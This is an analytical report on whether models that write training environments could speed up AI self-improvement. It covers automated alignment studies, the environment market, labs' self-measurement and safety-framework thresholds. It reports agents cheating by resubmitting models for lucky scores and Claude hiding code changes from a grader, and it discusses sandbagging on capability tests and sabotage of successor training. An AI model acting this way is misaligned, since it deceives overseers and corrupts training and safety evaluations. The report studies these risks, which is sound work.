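In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a wider choice of methods but kept a fixed measure of success. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery of the user and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes with each method and saw the scores. A monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

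A method's score on a benchmark was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed, so raising a model from 40% to 70% scored one half. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean (multiplying them and taking the root), so a method that made no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

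On all ten problems, the best-scoring method also beat the unmodified model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The chosen methods kept their benefit on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But each person submitted a single idea and never saw a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, so the agents would probably win even if both sides had equal judgement. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

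Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results. This could mean that the agents don't need human guidance, as the researchers suggest, or that the first idea matters little when an agent can test 150 others.

A smaller experiment comes closer to self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct all ten problems at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 (158 against 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index). Sonnet 5 could only write training data, not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets. The best, with about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public datasets, brought the early version's score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

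This is one of the few cases in which a model wrote training material for a more capable one and the result was close to a company's own. However, it concerns the model's behaviour, not its abilities. The 65% also probably makes the result look better than it is, because it comes from the same automated audit that the researchers used to select the best of the 50 sets.

Agents trying to raise a score may also cheat. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) focuses more on honest mistakes, arguing that much alignment research is hard to check, so automated work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The ten problems avoid this difficulty because they already had public benchmarks.

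### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent without a fixed measure of success. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet published. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data no longer resembles the data the model was built for. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model usage, and separate computing credits. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

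They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and run hundreds of experiments, with only occasional technical help. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, but they judged their results poorly. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other, the agent dismissed six approaches within 14 hours, using small or artificial tests, and then argued that no method of the kind could work, although it had more than 100 hours left.

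The agents had AI reviewers, which identified many of the flaws that the human experts later named. Over about 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims instead of starting again with a better design. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such a reviewer could supply a reward for training better researchers, but they can't tell whether it recognises good work, because both papers were bad and it may reject everything.

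A second run of the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, although that agent found more realistic data and spent its whole budget in just over two days. The sample is very small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Several members of the core team think imminent runaway self-improvement is unlikely, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. But both verdicts were clear, and readers can check the reasons for them in the published reviews.

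Claude Opus 4.8 did the work in both Kirgis and colleagues' study and the main alignment study, so a difference in models doesn't explain the different outcomes. The automated alignment researchers got a score after every attempt and could keep the highest-scoring method, whereas the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to decide for themselves whether an experiment was worth running and whether its result supported a conclusion.

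### Are the two skills really different?

No published study seems to have measured how well the same model writes training environments and how well it directs training under comparable conditions. Separate studies allow a rough comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5's environment code ran successfully 99% of the time in the Agent World Model tests, but the model scored only 9.9 on PostTrainBench, little better than no training. This fits the claim that writing reward functions and environments takes less skill than directing training, although nobody trained a model on those environments.

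The dates also suggest that open-ended research is harder for models than writing rewards or environments. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote rewards for simulated robots that beat published human ones, and by 2025 models were writing environments that improved smaller language models. In 2026, agents beat official releases on narrow post-training benchmarks, but they still failed at open-ended research in the August 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues. However, the dates also depend on when researchers chose to run each test and how strict it was. In 2025, a paper written by the AI Scientist-v2 system scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. By that measure, models could automate research at about the same time as they could write environments.

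Trial and error explains part of the apparent difference. Eureka and the automated alignment researchers could make dozens of attempts and keep the best, but an agent writing a research paper produces only one paper, with no score to guide it. Without this kind of trial and error, even GPT-6 Astra wrote graders that rejected about a third of correct solutions.

The studies also differ in the help people gave the agents. People wrote the filters that discard bad environments and the rules that made GLM-5.2 change strategy, but gave Opus 4.8 only general advice on the research questions. An agent with as much specialised help might do better at research, although Kirgis and colleagues had limited success when they used Claude Fable 5 to improve their set-up.

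The standard of success also differs, partly for a good reason. Training can tolerate some faulty environments, but a paper fails if its central experiment is unsound. The researchers who rejected the agents' papers did find a few minor results interesting, so a more lenient test that counted useful findings would have shown some success. Conversely, experts asked to approve each environment individually would reject many that are useful for training in bulk.

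Much post-training work aims to improve a benchmark score, and agents are already fairly good at this. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on raising well-specified scores. The more it depends on raising scores, the less their two rejections should reassure anyone worried about self-improvement.

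## Reports from AI companies and their environment suppliers

Most of the published experiments used small models and tasks that researchers made for the experiments. AI companies train far stronger models on tasks that they write themselves or buy from suppliers, and they publish little about the models or the tasks. People who buy and sell these tasks know what a good one costs, who writes it and how often a hastily made one turns out to be worthless, but their accounts are informal and many of them have a commercial interest.

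### What buyers and sellers told Epoch AI

For their study in early 2026, Barber and Denain held calls with nine people and received written answers from nine more. The 18 worked at startups that build environments, at leading AI companies, and at newer, smaller AI developers. Barber and Denain quote them anonymously, and many of the remarks come from a single person.

Besides a suitable pass rate, the interviewees mainly wanted graders that a model can't trick. Reward hacking was still the chief concern, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. Robust graders are harder to provide than a suitable pass rate. A pipeline can measure pass rates by letting the trained model try each task, but one founder said that robust graders need a great many rounds of revision. Rajan's audits suggest that this revision has to start again with each new model.

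The interviewees said little about machine learning when they described who does this work well. Building an environment is mostly software engineering. One founder said domain knowledge and expert prompting matter more than machine learning skill for writing the tasks. A researcher thought that a heavy user of the coding agent Claude Code might be better than an AI researcher at finding the limits of current models. Others mentioned a feel for how people use the tools and experience creating benchmarks that other people adopt.

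This is direct testimony that writing training signal takes less research skill than research does, but the work may still be hard for a model. The sceptics also think domain knowledge is what matters, and models already have a lot of it in fields such as programming and medicine. Knowing where the newest model fails is a separate skill, which heavy users learn from months of disappointing results on real work. A model lacks that experience unless somebody gives it records of what users wanted and where they gave up. Companies with popular products have such records, and Barber and Denain note that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can build training tasks from its users' data.

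One lab researcher said that the usual way to imitate a website is to "vibe code" it, letting a model write the software with little checking, and that this has produced many buggy, useless environments. Prices suggest that buyers value accuracy. A simple replica of a website costs about $20,000, whereas one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a product as complex as Slack. The researcher's complaint is partly about haste, since a seller who compared the copy with the original more carefully would have caught many of the bugs. It also predates the strongest models of late 2026.

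Suppliers find it hard to produce more tasks without lowering quality. One founder called this the main bottleneck and said finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. A researcher wondered how to make sure contractors weren't passing the job to a language model.

### What free authorship would save

Several interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000. To calculate how much a company would save if a model wrote its tasks for free, we also need the cost of training on a task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated this cost in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, written for their company Mechanize, which sells environments.

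They noted that attempts at the hardest tasks already averaged about 100,000 tokens and were growing about fivefold a year, so they expected 500,000 tokens within a year. They priced these at $15 per million, the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4 output. One attempt therefore costs $7.50, and a training run with 64 attempts per task costs $480 per task. They assumed that a company uses each task in five runs, including research runs and the final one, which brings the total to $2,400.

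A task that costs $200 to write then costs $2,600 in total, and one that costs $2,000 to write costs $4,400. If writing were free, either task would cost $2,400, so the same money would buy about 1.1 times as many of the cheaper tasks and about 1.8 times as many of the more expensive ones.

The result depends heavily on the cost of compute, which nobody outside the companies knows. Greenblatt put the cost of an attempt far below $7.50, while the reader who corrected him expected many more attempts per task. The table shows how many times as many tasks a company could afford under different assumptions:

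| Compute per task | Where the figure comes from | If tasks cost $200 to write | If tasks cost $2,000 to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| $480 | Mechanize's estimate, with each task used in one run | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| $1,000 | Top of Greenblatt's range | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| $2,400 | Mechanize's estimate, with each task used in five runs | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| $10,000 | The reader's 10,000 attempts, at $1 each | 1.02 | 1.2 |

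Mechanize's figure of $7.50 per attempt is the price a customer would pay, which is more than an AI company spends to run its own model. Erdil and colleagues defend using this price by arguing that the company could have sold the same computing power to customers.

Like Greenblatt, Mechanize thinks expensive compute justifies paying more for tasks, because poor tasks waste it. In August 2025 it predicted that AI companies would turn away from automatically generated tasks and be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. The prices interviewees gave about six months later were mostly lower. Mechanize would profit from the trend it predicted, but its point about waste is sound, and its figures can be used to test that point.

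Suppose that model-written tasks are free, but some are useless for training and the rest are as useful as tasks written by experts. The company spends $2,400 in compute on each task, whether or not it is useful. If expert tasks cost $200 each, the free tasks are a better buy only if more than 92% of the free tasks are useful (2,400/2,600). If expert tasks cost $2,000 each, the threshold falls to about 55% (2,400/4,400).

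However, a company can discard many bad tasks before training by running trial attempts on them. Sixteen attempts, the number used in the Endless Terminals pipeline, would cost $120 at $7.50 each. If half the candidates failed, the trials would cost $240 for each surviving task, about the price of the cheapest expert tasks. Trials don't catch every fault. But this calculation also assumes that every expert task is good, and audits have found many faults in human-written tests.

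The figure of 1.8 limits the gain only if the model writes the same tasks that experts would have written. It might instead write harder tasks, or write them sooner. Tasks become too easy as the model being trained improves, and a pipeline could replace them overnight, whereas suppliers tend to sell in contracts worth six or seven figures a quarter. Exclusive rights to a supplier's tasks also cost four to five times as much as shared rights, while a company already has exclusive use of tasks its own model writes.

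A model could also write more tasks than suppliers can. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $2,000 each, that would buy 500,000 tasks. If each task took an expert two days, the work would occupy 4,000 experts for a year. Finding that many should be possible, since Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, works with tens of thousands of experts (Gold, 2026, *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, CNN). Checking a million days of their work would be much harder. A founder told Barber and Denain that only the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality limited the company's revenue.

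Money saved on environments would buy the largest companies relatively little extra computing. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. Moving an entire $1 billion environment budget into computing on that scale would add about 5%. The $1 billion figure is for Anthropic, which is smaller than OpenAI. If model-written tasks speed up AI progress substantially, it will be because they are better, faster to produce or more plentiful than human-written ones.

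### The market late in 2026

Demand for this kind of training has grown quickly. Scale AI, a data supplier, told Alex Kantrowitz that reinforcement learning made up more than half of its training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). A PitchBook analyst quoted by Gold estimated that the industry supplying this training was worth at least $17 billion. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds environments (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

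Suppliers now build whole invented companies. The radio station WOWO summarised a report in *The Atlantic* about Cirrus Sleep, a fictional pillow manufacturer in an environment built by Turing, which also made the calendar tasks. Its employees have salaries, performance reviews, disputes and gossip. A simulated lawsuit over a death in an assisted-living facility comes with more than 100 documents, including a death certificate and internal correspondence. Former lawyers, investment bankers and management consultants write such scenarios. A lawyer knows which documents a court would find important and which details should conflict, though a language model could produce 100 plausible documents in minutes.

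AI companies are also writing more of their own tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. A company that does the work itself avoids the supplier's profit margin and keeps its training priorities secret. It may also know more than any supplier about a subject such as AI research. Tasks that teach AI research are probably the most important for self-improvement, and outsiders are least likely to see them.

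American suppliers also sell to Chinese AI companies. ChinaTalk, a newsletter, found at least nine that do and put the sales at roughly half a billion dollars. That figure covers much more than environments. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, *Forbes* estimated that the six largest Chinese AI companies spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, and nobody has published a separate estimate for environments. China's share of revenue varies widely between suppliers. ChinaTalk reports that AfterQuery gets half of its $100 million in annual recurring revenue from China, whereas Mercor got 2% of its revenue there in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to win more Chinese customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data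 Grows*.

Suppliers have good reason to sell a finished environment widely and soon, because reselling it costs almost nothing and its value falls as models improve. Chinese buyers reportedly ask for the same products that Anthropic and OpenAI bought, because those companies have already paid to find out that they work. ChinaTalk remarks that, once an environment is old enough, a developer might as well have GPT-6 Astra make one rather than buy it.

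The Chinese supplier UniPat was reportedly raising about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion when it was less than a year old, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a long article on the Chinese data industry. The article also reports that Chinese developers have become stricter buyers. They have started to calculate the return on their purchases and to train models with and without a data set to see what it contributes, and they have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess.

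### Why companies still pay people

AI companies have the strongest models and a reason to save money, yet they still pay experts, some of them hundreds of dollars an hour. This is some evidence that models can't yet write tasks as well as people can in fields where the important knowledge comes from practice. Alice Chiao, a doctor who works with Mercor, bases scenarios on cases from her decades in emergency and primary care. She told Gold that models sometimes give answers she wouldn't have thought of, and sometimes give misleading, alarmist or unsafe ones. Mercor's experts agree on grading rubrics with colleagues in the same field.

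But continued payments don't prove that people write much better tasks than models do. Mechanize estimates that a company spends $2,400 on compute per task, whether the task is bought or free, so a $200 task is worth buying if it teaches only 8% more than a free one. A company would therefore keep paying people $200 a task even if its models were nearly as good. A $2,000 task would have to teach 83% more, so payments at the top of the range are better evidence that people still write much better tasks, at least of that kind.

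Paying a person for a task doesn't prove that a person wrote it. Contractors may use language models, and Huxiu mentions reports of Chinese suppliers selling synthetic data that an expert had only endorsed. Some of the premium paid for human-written tasks may therefore be going to machine-written ones. A buyer who tests how much each purchase improves a model would notice if such tasks were bad, and wouldn't need to care who wrote them if they were good.

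Spending on people can grow even when models write most of the tasks. For example, a company might train on 10,000 tasks one year, all written by people, and on 100,000 the next, 80% of them written by models. People would then write 20,000 tasks, twice as many as before. No company has published the share of its tasks that models write.

Companies also buy material that no model can write. ChinaTalk reports that suppliers spend huge sums on companies' private code, which contains real bugs and the fixes engineers made. LegoEnv's experiments suggest that such material is valuable, since the trained model learned less when invented data replaced real data. A company might need people to supply this material even if a model did all the work of turning it into tasks.

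The falling value of old environments is consistent with models replacing human authors for some tasks but not others. If a current model can replace an environment that a supplier sold a year or two ago, models can already write tasks that once required people. But those tasks are most useful to developers who are behind. The company with the strongest model needs tasks that its model still fails, and human authors will probably keep their advantage longest in writing those.

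### What the companies measure about themselves

Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic rated its work from internal records such as Slack messages. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

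Neither Mint nor Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives a separate figure for writing training environments, so the 26% could include a lot of environment writing or hardly any.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, comes slightly closer to the topic. It announces that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. In June, agents had still been doing less work than people.

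OpenAI sorted the agents' work into six phases, again following Epoch. Writing environments would mostly belong in the phase called "building code and datasets". Agent use grew in every phase between January and August, while high-level planning remained rare. This fits the idea that models are taking over the making of training material before the choice of research direction. But "building code and datasets" also covers ordinary programming, which is probably most of it, and Help Net Security gives no figure for environments alone. A finer breakdown would be possible, since according to Irtafax's Ukrainian news article *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, Epoch's framework divides the work of an AI company into more than 60 tasks.

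The same article reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Greenblatt guessed that engineers take a few days to make a high-quality new class of environments. If OpenAI's agents need as much help with environments as with other work, people are still correcting them during jobs that would take an engineer much less than a few days.

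In one Anthropic demonstration, agents did the research while people remained responsible for the training signal. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes agents studying whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. After 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 in compute, the agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's result and the best possible one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. In the low-skill argument, writing such a rubric is the easy part, but Anthropic hasn't reported whether its agents could have written an equally good one.

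The companies produce all these figures themselves, and some come from their own models. In June, Anthropic used Claude to judge whether Claude's coding sessions had succeeded. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledged, in the case of the index, that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR considered the company's staff survey weak evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

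For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal benchmark scores, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The gap suggests that the staff were overestimating, or that something other than their working hours, such as compute, limits progress.

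METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) cautions that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Models can most easily write good training material for these tasks, so a loop in which models wrote environments would show up there first, but so would almost any other improvement in training.

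METR may know more about the cause of the speed-up than it can publish, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether machine-written environments account for much of the speed-up.

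## Whether safety assessments test this route

AI companies publish policies that state how capable a model must be at AI research before they would take stronger precautions. Depending on what a company measures, its assessments of this ability could miss a model that writes excellent training environments but is poor at the rest of research.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, and OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The table paraphrases their thresholds for AI research:

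| Developer | Threshold | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replacement | Models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five |
| Anthropic | Speed-up | AI capabilities as a whole improve at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research or engineering |
| OpenAI | High | The model has the same effect as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
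| OpenAI | Critical, leading indicator | The model is a superhuman research scientist |
| OpenAI | Critical, lagging indicator | The model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Acceleration | Developers have used the model to speed up AI development, and progress is substantially faster than in the past |
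| Google DeepMind | Automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |

### A model that only writes environments

A specialist model might write better training tasks and graders than any human expert but be unable to choose a research question or judge an experiment. It would not meet Anthropic's replacement condition or count as a superhuman research scientist, because it could take over only one part of the work. Whether it would cross Google DeepMind's automation threshold is less clear, since "any team" could mean every team or at least one, though "every team" seems the more natural reading. If it means at least one, and Google has a team that only builds training environments, a specialist that took over that team's work would cross the threshold.

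The speed-up thresholds depend on results, so in principle they would capture the specialist's effect. Anthropic's threshold is the most precise. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple over some period, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) over the same period.

Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling an input doesn't necessarily double progress. If the specialist replaced tasks that Anthropic used to buy from outside experts, it would save Anthropic's own researchers few hours, so a survey of their productivity would show little change even if the new tasks made every training run much more effective.

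The specialist could still fall outside Anthropic's threshold for two reasons. First, Anthropic has to find it plausible that automated research or engineering, rather than factors such as extra staff or compute, caused much of the doubling. Barber and Denain's interviewees say building environments is mostly software engineering, but a company might attribute the gain to better data instead. Second, the trend has to look likely to lead to even greater acceleration, so a one-off gain wouldn't count.

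OpenAI's lagging indicator requires a much larger effect. Its example is a generational improvement in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. A specialist model that tripled the rate of progress would fall well short of that fivefold speedup. The High threshold would be easier to reach, because a specialist might help OpenAI as much as giving every researcher an assistant. But a company that compares a model with a research engineer will probably test general engineering, not what other models learn from the tasks it writes.

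Google DeepMind does not quantify "substantially" in its acceleration threshold. The company expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into workflows, a description that fits the environment pipelines well. But a model crosses the threshold only after progress has sped up.

### What counts as evidence

Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it would count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. OpenAI relies on capability evaluations, including automated tests that it can repeat for every release, with occasional deeper checks. Its internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation to leadership.

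Google DeepMind uses "early warning" evaluations, and for AI research it may also use information about how much its models are speeding up its own work. It reasons that other groups are unlikely to put much more effort into accelerating AI research than Google does.

Records of actual progress are the best evidence about the specialist, because they would reflect its effect even if no test involved writing environments. But a gradual change becomes clear in these records only late. If better environments made a company's progress 25% faster each year than the year before, then after three years progress would be 1.95 times as fast as at the start, still just under Anthropic's threshold. In those three years, the company would have made about 4.8 years' worth of progress at the old rate. Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with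 less demanding precautions.

A model can also write environments before its public release, which usually prompts a safety assessment. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, though it may also check earlier versions. Anthropic's risk reports cover some internal models, including at least those that do large-scale, fully autonomous research. A model that writes tasks for engineers to review doesn't meet that description, so for a report to cover it, Anthropic would have to judge separately that it posed a significantly greater risk than earlier models.

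The companies also mostly judge themselves. The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (the document that reports a model's tests) lists several outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. The essay argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A commentary on the third policy, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement but says the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Outside evaluators would need access to training runs to help with the specialist, because the value of an environment shows in what a model learns from it.

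### What recent assessments measured

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a model released in May 2026, concludes that the threat model for automated research doesn't apply. The main reason is that Opus 4.8's capabilities fall between those of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The section on AI research covers autonomy evaluations, the trend in an index of general capability, and five examples of Opus 4.8 falling short of human researchers. None of its headings mentions building training environments, though a general autonomy test might include some of that work.

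The headings of the five examples name faults such as fabrication, ignoring a correction and skipping an easy check. These faults are good reasons to doubt that a model could replace a researcher, but they matter less for a model that writes environments, because a pipeline can run each check automatically and discard the environments that fail. The 4-billion-parameter model that writes EvoEnv's environments produced many faulty ones, and the models trained on those that passed EvoEnv's filters still improved.

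The verdicts on newer models also rest partly on comparison with other models. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, did not cross the threshold, meaning that Anthropic had not found a doubling that met its conditions. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is broadly similar or less capable, scoring 167.93 on the capability index against 169.12 for Opus 5.5. It treated the much weaker Claude Haiku 5.5 the same way.

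This reasoning is sound for replacing researchers, but a general index is a poor measure of how well a model writes environments. The stronger Opus 4.6 often failed the office tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for AutoGym. A cheaper model might even be more useful for writing tasks, since a company can afford to have it write more and discard more.

An index of benchmark results can also overstate how much models have improved overall. Models trained on machine-written tasks improve most on similar tasks, so training in environments that resemble the benchmarks would raise the index faster than it improved capabilities the benchmarks don't cover.

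The finding for Opus 5.5 may be close, since METR's October estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic is uncertain enough to include a doubling. METR's comparison period, before October 2025, may already include some help from AI. If it does, the true ratio is larger, because Anthropic's baseline is meant to exclude such help. But METR's estimate varies a lot with the method of analysis, and a single year of faster growth may not last.

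METR objected to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the grounds that progress could accelerate dramatically well before full automation. A specialist model that supplies only the training tasks is a more extreme case, because people might still do most of the research and engineering.

Anthropic's present threshold, as written, covers METR's case, since a doubling in the rate of capabilities progress is enough even without full automation. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant this rate and not the productivity of researchers, and described the change as minor. The clarification doesn't answer METR's complaint about evidence. To show that the risk is low, a risk report now has to establish that no doubling has occurred or is about to, and a list of things a model does worse than a researcher can't establish that.

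OpenAI's public figures also concern research help in general. Its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, which Fortune (2026) also quotes, is relevant to the High threshold but measures effort, not the value of the work. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI has also written that "Fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today". That could be true even of a company whose models wrote every training task, as long as people chose which tasks to use and started the training runs.

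### Sabotage, and help for outsiders

One of Anthropic's other thresholds does apply to models that write environments. It concerns misaligned systems that could carry out sabotage, and it mentions the opportunity to manipulate how successor models are trained. Anthropic considers Opus 5.5 subject to this threshold, and in August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk from very low to low. Anthropic has already seen behavior of this kind in training, when Claude hid code changes from an automated grader so that its work would pass.

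Anthropic also plans to log all its critical development work and have AI systems search the logs for signs of trouble, including training data that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. Such a search might find a corrupted environment, but it wouldn't measure how much thousands of sound environments speed up the next model's improvement.

In June 2026 Anthropic announced limits on the help that Claude Fable 5 gives with frontier model development. It expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The announcement, quoted in Willison (2026), lists pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design. Training environments aren't on the list, but these were only examples, so the limits might have covered environments too. Requests to build them would be hard to spot, because a request for a code repository with a planted bug and a set of tests looks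 like ordinary programming.

Willison objected that Claude would give worse help without telling the user, and adds that Anthropic walked the policy back after researchers protested. Even the original version did not hinder self-improvement at Anthropic. Willison also quotes Jeremy Howard's complaint that the company with the leading model was restricting others while using that model for its own frontier research.

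### A test for one model

A company could measure the effect directly by combining methods that researchers have already used on smaller models:

1. Keep the training code, the learning settings and the compute for each training run fixed.
2. Have the model under test write 1,000 environments with graders, using the company's usual source material and automatic filters, and record how much help engineers give.
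3. Train one copy of the model on these environments, another on 1,000 that experts wrote, and a third on 1,000 from the company's existing stock.
4. Score all three on held-out benchmarks, including some in fields that the new environments don't cover.

The copy of the model trained in existing environments shows how much the model would gain from extra practice alone. Suppose the model scores 40% before training, 42% after training in existing environments, 50% after training in the experts' environments and 47% after training in its own. The experts' environments then add 8 points beyond extra practice and the model's add 5, so the model is about 63% as good as the experts at writing environments.

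A poor result would prove little unless the company tried hard to get the model's best work. It could fine-tune the model to write environments, as developers do for other inability arguments, and reward it using a predictor of how much learning each environment would produce, as Lin and colleagues did for research proposals. A model that recognised the test might also underperform by deliberately writing dull tasks, which OpenAI's framework calls sandbagging. Comparing the test environments with ones the model wrote earlier, in ordinary work, would give some protection against this.

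The comparison with experts doesn't show whether the gains would compound. For that, the company needs to vary the author and the learner separately. It takes the original model and the version that trained on its own environments, has each write a new set, and trains copies of both on each set. These results are invented, in benchmark points gained:

| Who wrote the environments | Gain when the original model trains on them | Gain when the improved model trains on them |
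|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Improved model | 4.6 | 3.1 |

Self-improvement follows the diagonal. The original model gains 4.0 points from its own tasks, and the improved model then gains 3.1 from its own. Reading down a column shows the effect of a better author, which is 0.6 points. Reading across a row shows that the improved model has less left to learn, which costs 1.5 points. If $k$ is the extra gain for each point by which the author has improved, and $h$ is the gain lost for each point by which the learner has improved, then

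$$\frac{\text{gain in the second round}}{\text{gain in the first round}} = 1 + k - h$$

In the example, $k = 0.6/4.0 = 0.15$ and $h = 1.5/4.0 = 0.375$, which gives 0.775. The gains shrink even though the improved model is a better author. They would grow if the better author added more than 1.5 points. The formula assumes that the two effects add and that each round takes the same time. If the second round took half as long, its 3.1 points would represent faster progress than the first round's 4.0.

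SWE-growth's repeated rounds changed the author and the learner together, so the results can't distinguish the effect of a weak author from that of a learner with little left to gain. Chen and colleagues' map game varied the designer but not the learner's starting point. A full test would need several training runs for each pairing of author and learner, and several thousand held-out tasks. LegoEnv used one run and 600 test tasks, which weren't enough to distinguish a gain of 2.7 points from no gain.

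A large company could afford the compute. Four cells, plus expert and old-stock environments for both learners, make eight conditions, or 24 runs if each is run three times. At Mechanize's estimate of $480 per task per run, 24 runs on 1,000 tasks would cost about $11.5 million, a little over 1% of the billion dollars Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments in a year.

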